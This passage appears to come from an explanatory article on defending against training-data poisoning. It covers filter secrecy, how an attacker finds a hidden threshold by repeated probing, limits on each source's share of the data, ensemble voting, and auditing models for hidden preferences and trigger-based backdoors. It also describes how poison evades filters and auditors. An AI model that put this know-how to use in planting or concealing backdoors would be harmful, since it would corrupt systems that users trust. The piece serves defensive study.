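Keeping some metrics secret or changing them occasionally helps when an attacker can disguise only the features they know about. The hidden model, for example, caught attackers who had probed only the visible one. But Koh and colleagues' poison passed five different filters and did not depend on which one the operator chose. Draganov and colleagues designed their poison to evade keyword searches and a language-model judge, yet it also passed the word-frequency and representation filters, so keeping those filters secret would have made no difference.

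Secrecy also fails if the attacker can see which records the operator accepts. An attacker can locate a hidden threshold to within 1% of the original range in seven attempts by submitting the middle value and halving the range after each answer. The operator can make this harder by hiding which records the filter rejected. Adding more filters can still help, because the attacker has to satisfy them all at once. For example, the slab filter prevented most of the damage on handwritten digits.

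Limiting each contributor's influence works no matter how normal the poison looks. Phantom Transfer was tested mainly with whole poisoned datasets. If no source could supply more than 5% of the data, an attacker would have to control many sources to poison that much. The limit is weaker against attacks that need a fixed number of records. For example, 250 poisoned documents are only 2.5% of a 10,000-document dataset, so one source could supply them all.

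Operators can also limit the influence of each record during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* lists several such methods, including a cap on the size of each gradient and a vote among many models. For example, suppose the email provider divides 10,000 training messages among 50 filters, using a fixed rule that assigns each message to only one filter. Each added poisoned message can then change at most one vote. If 40 filters classify a new message as legitimate and ten classify it as spam, the attacker needs at least 16 poisoned messages to change the majority.

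That guarantee needs no assumption about what poison looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* likewise describes defences that can certify no attack within a given budget will succeed. But 16 messages is a small budget, and each filter has learned from only 200 messages, so it will probably be less accurate than one trained on all 10,000. Stronger regularisation also reduces the effect of any single record, but Koh and colleagues found that it could make a classifier more vulnerable to their attacks.

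### Auditing the finished model

If the data look normal, the operator can test the model by asking it questions. Draganov and colleagues asked their models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of models poisoned with the standard Phantom Transfer attack and 30% of the evaluations of a clean model.

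This is much better than any data filter's result, but the false-alarm rate is high. If one model in 100 were poisoned and these rates held, only about 3% of flagged models would be poisoned. The questions also suited the attack, since asking about favourites is a natural way to expose a hidden preference. Petri, an automated system in which one model interrogates another, gave nearly the same scores to poisoned and clean models. A third method, which has the model complete openings such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results.

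The researchers then made a version with a backdoor by mixing 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones, so that mentions of Ronald Reagan made the model more likely to favour Catholicism. Direct questions and unfinished sentences were much less effective on these models, because an auditor who doesn't mention the trigger mostly sees normal behaviour.

Inspecting the model's internals may avoid the need to guess the trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, along with provenance checks, but they did not test either against their attack. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned and could still see a difference between the representations of poisoned and clean images, although it was much smaller than in ordinary attacks. A better detector might find that difference without that knowledge. Qi and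 colleagues also cite attacks that removed the difference completely by controlling the training process, so inspecting representations may not reveal poisoning in a pretrained model downloaded from a stranger.
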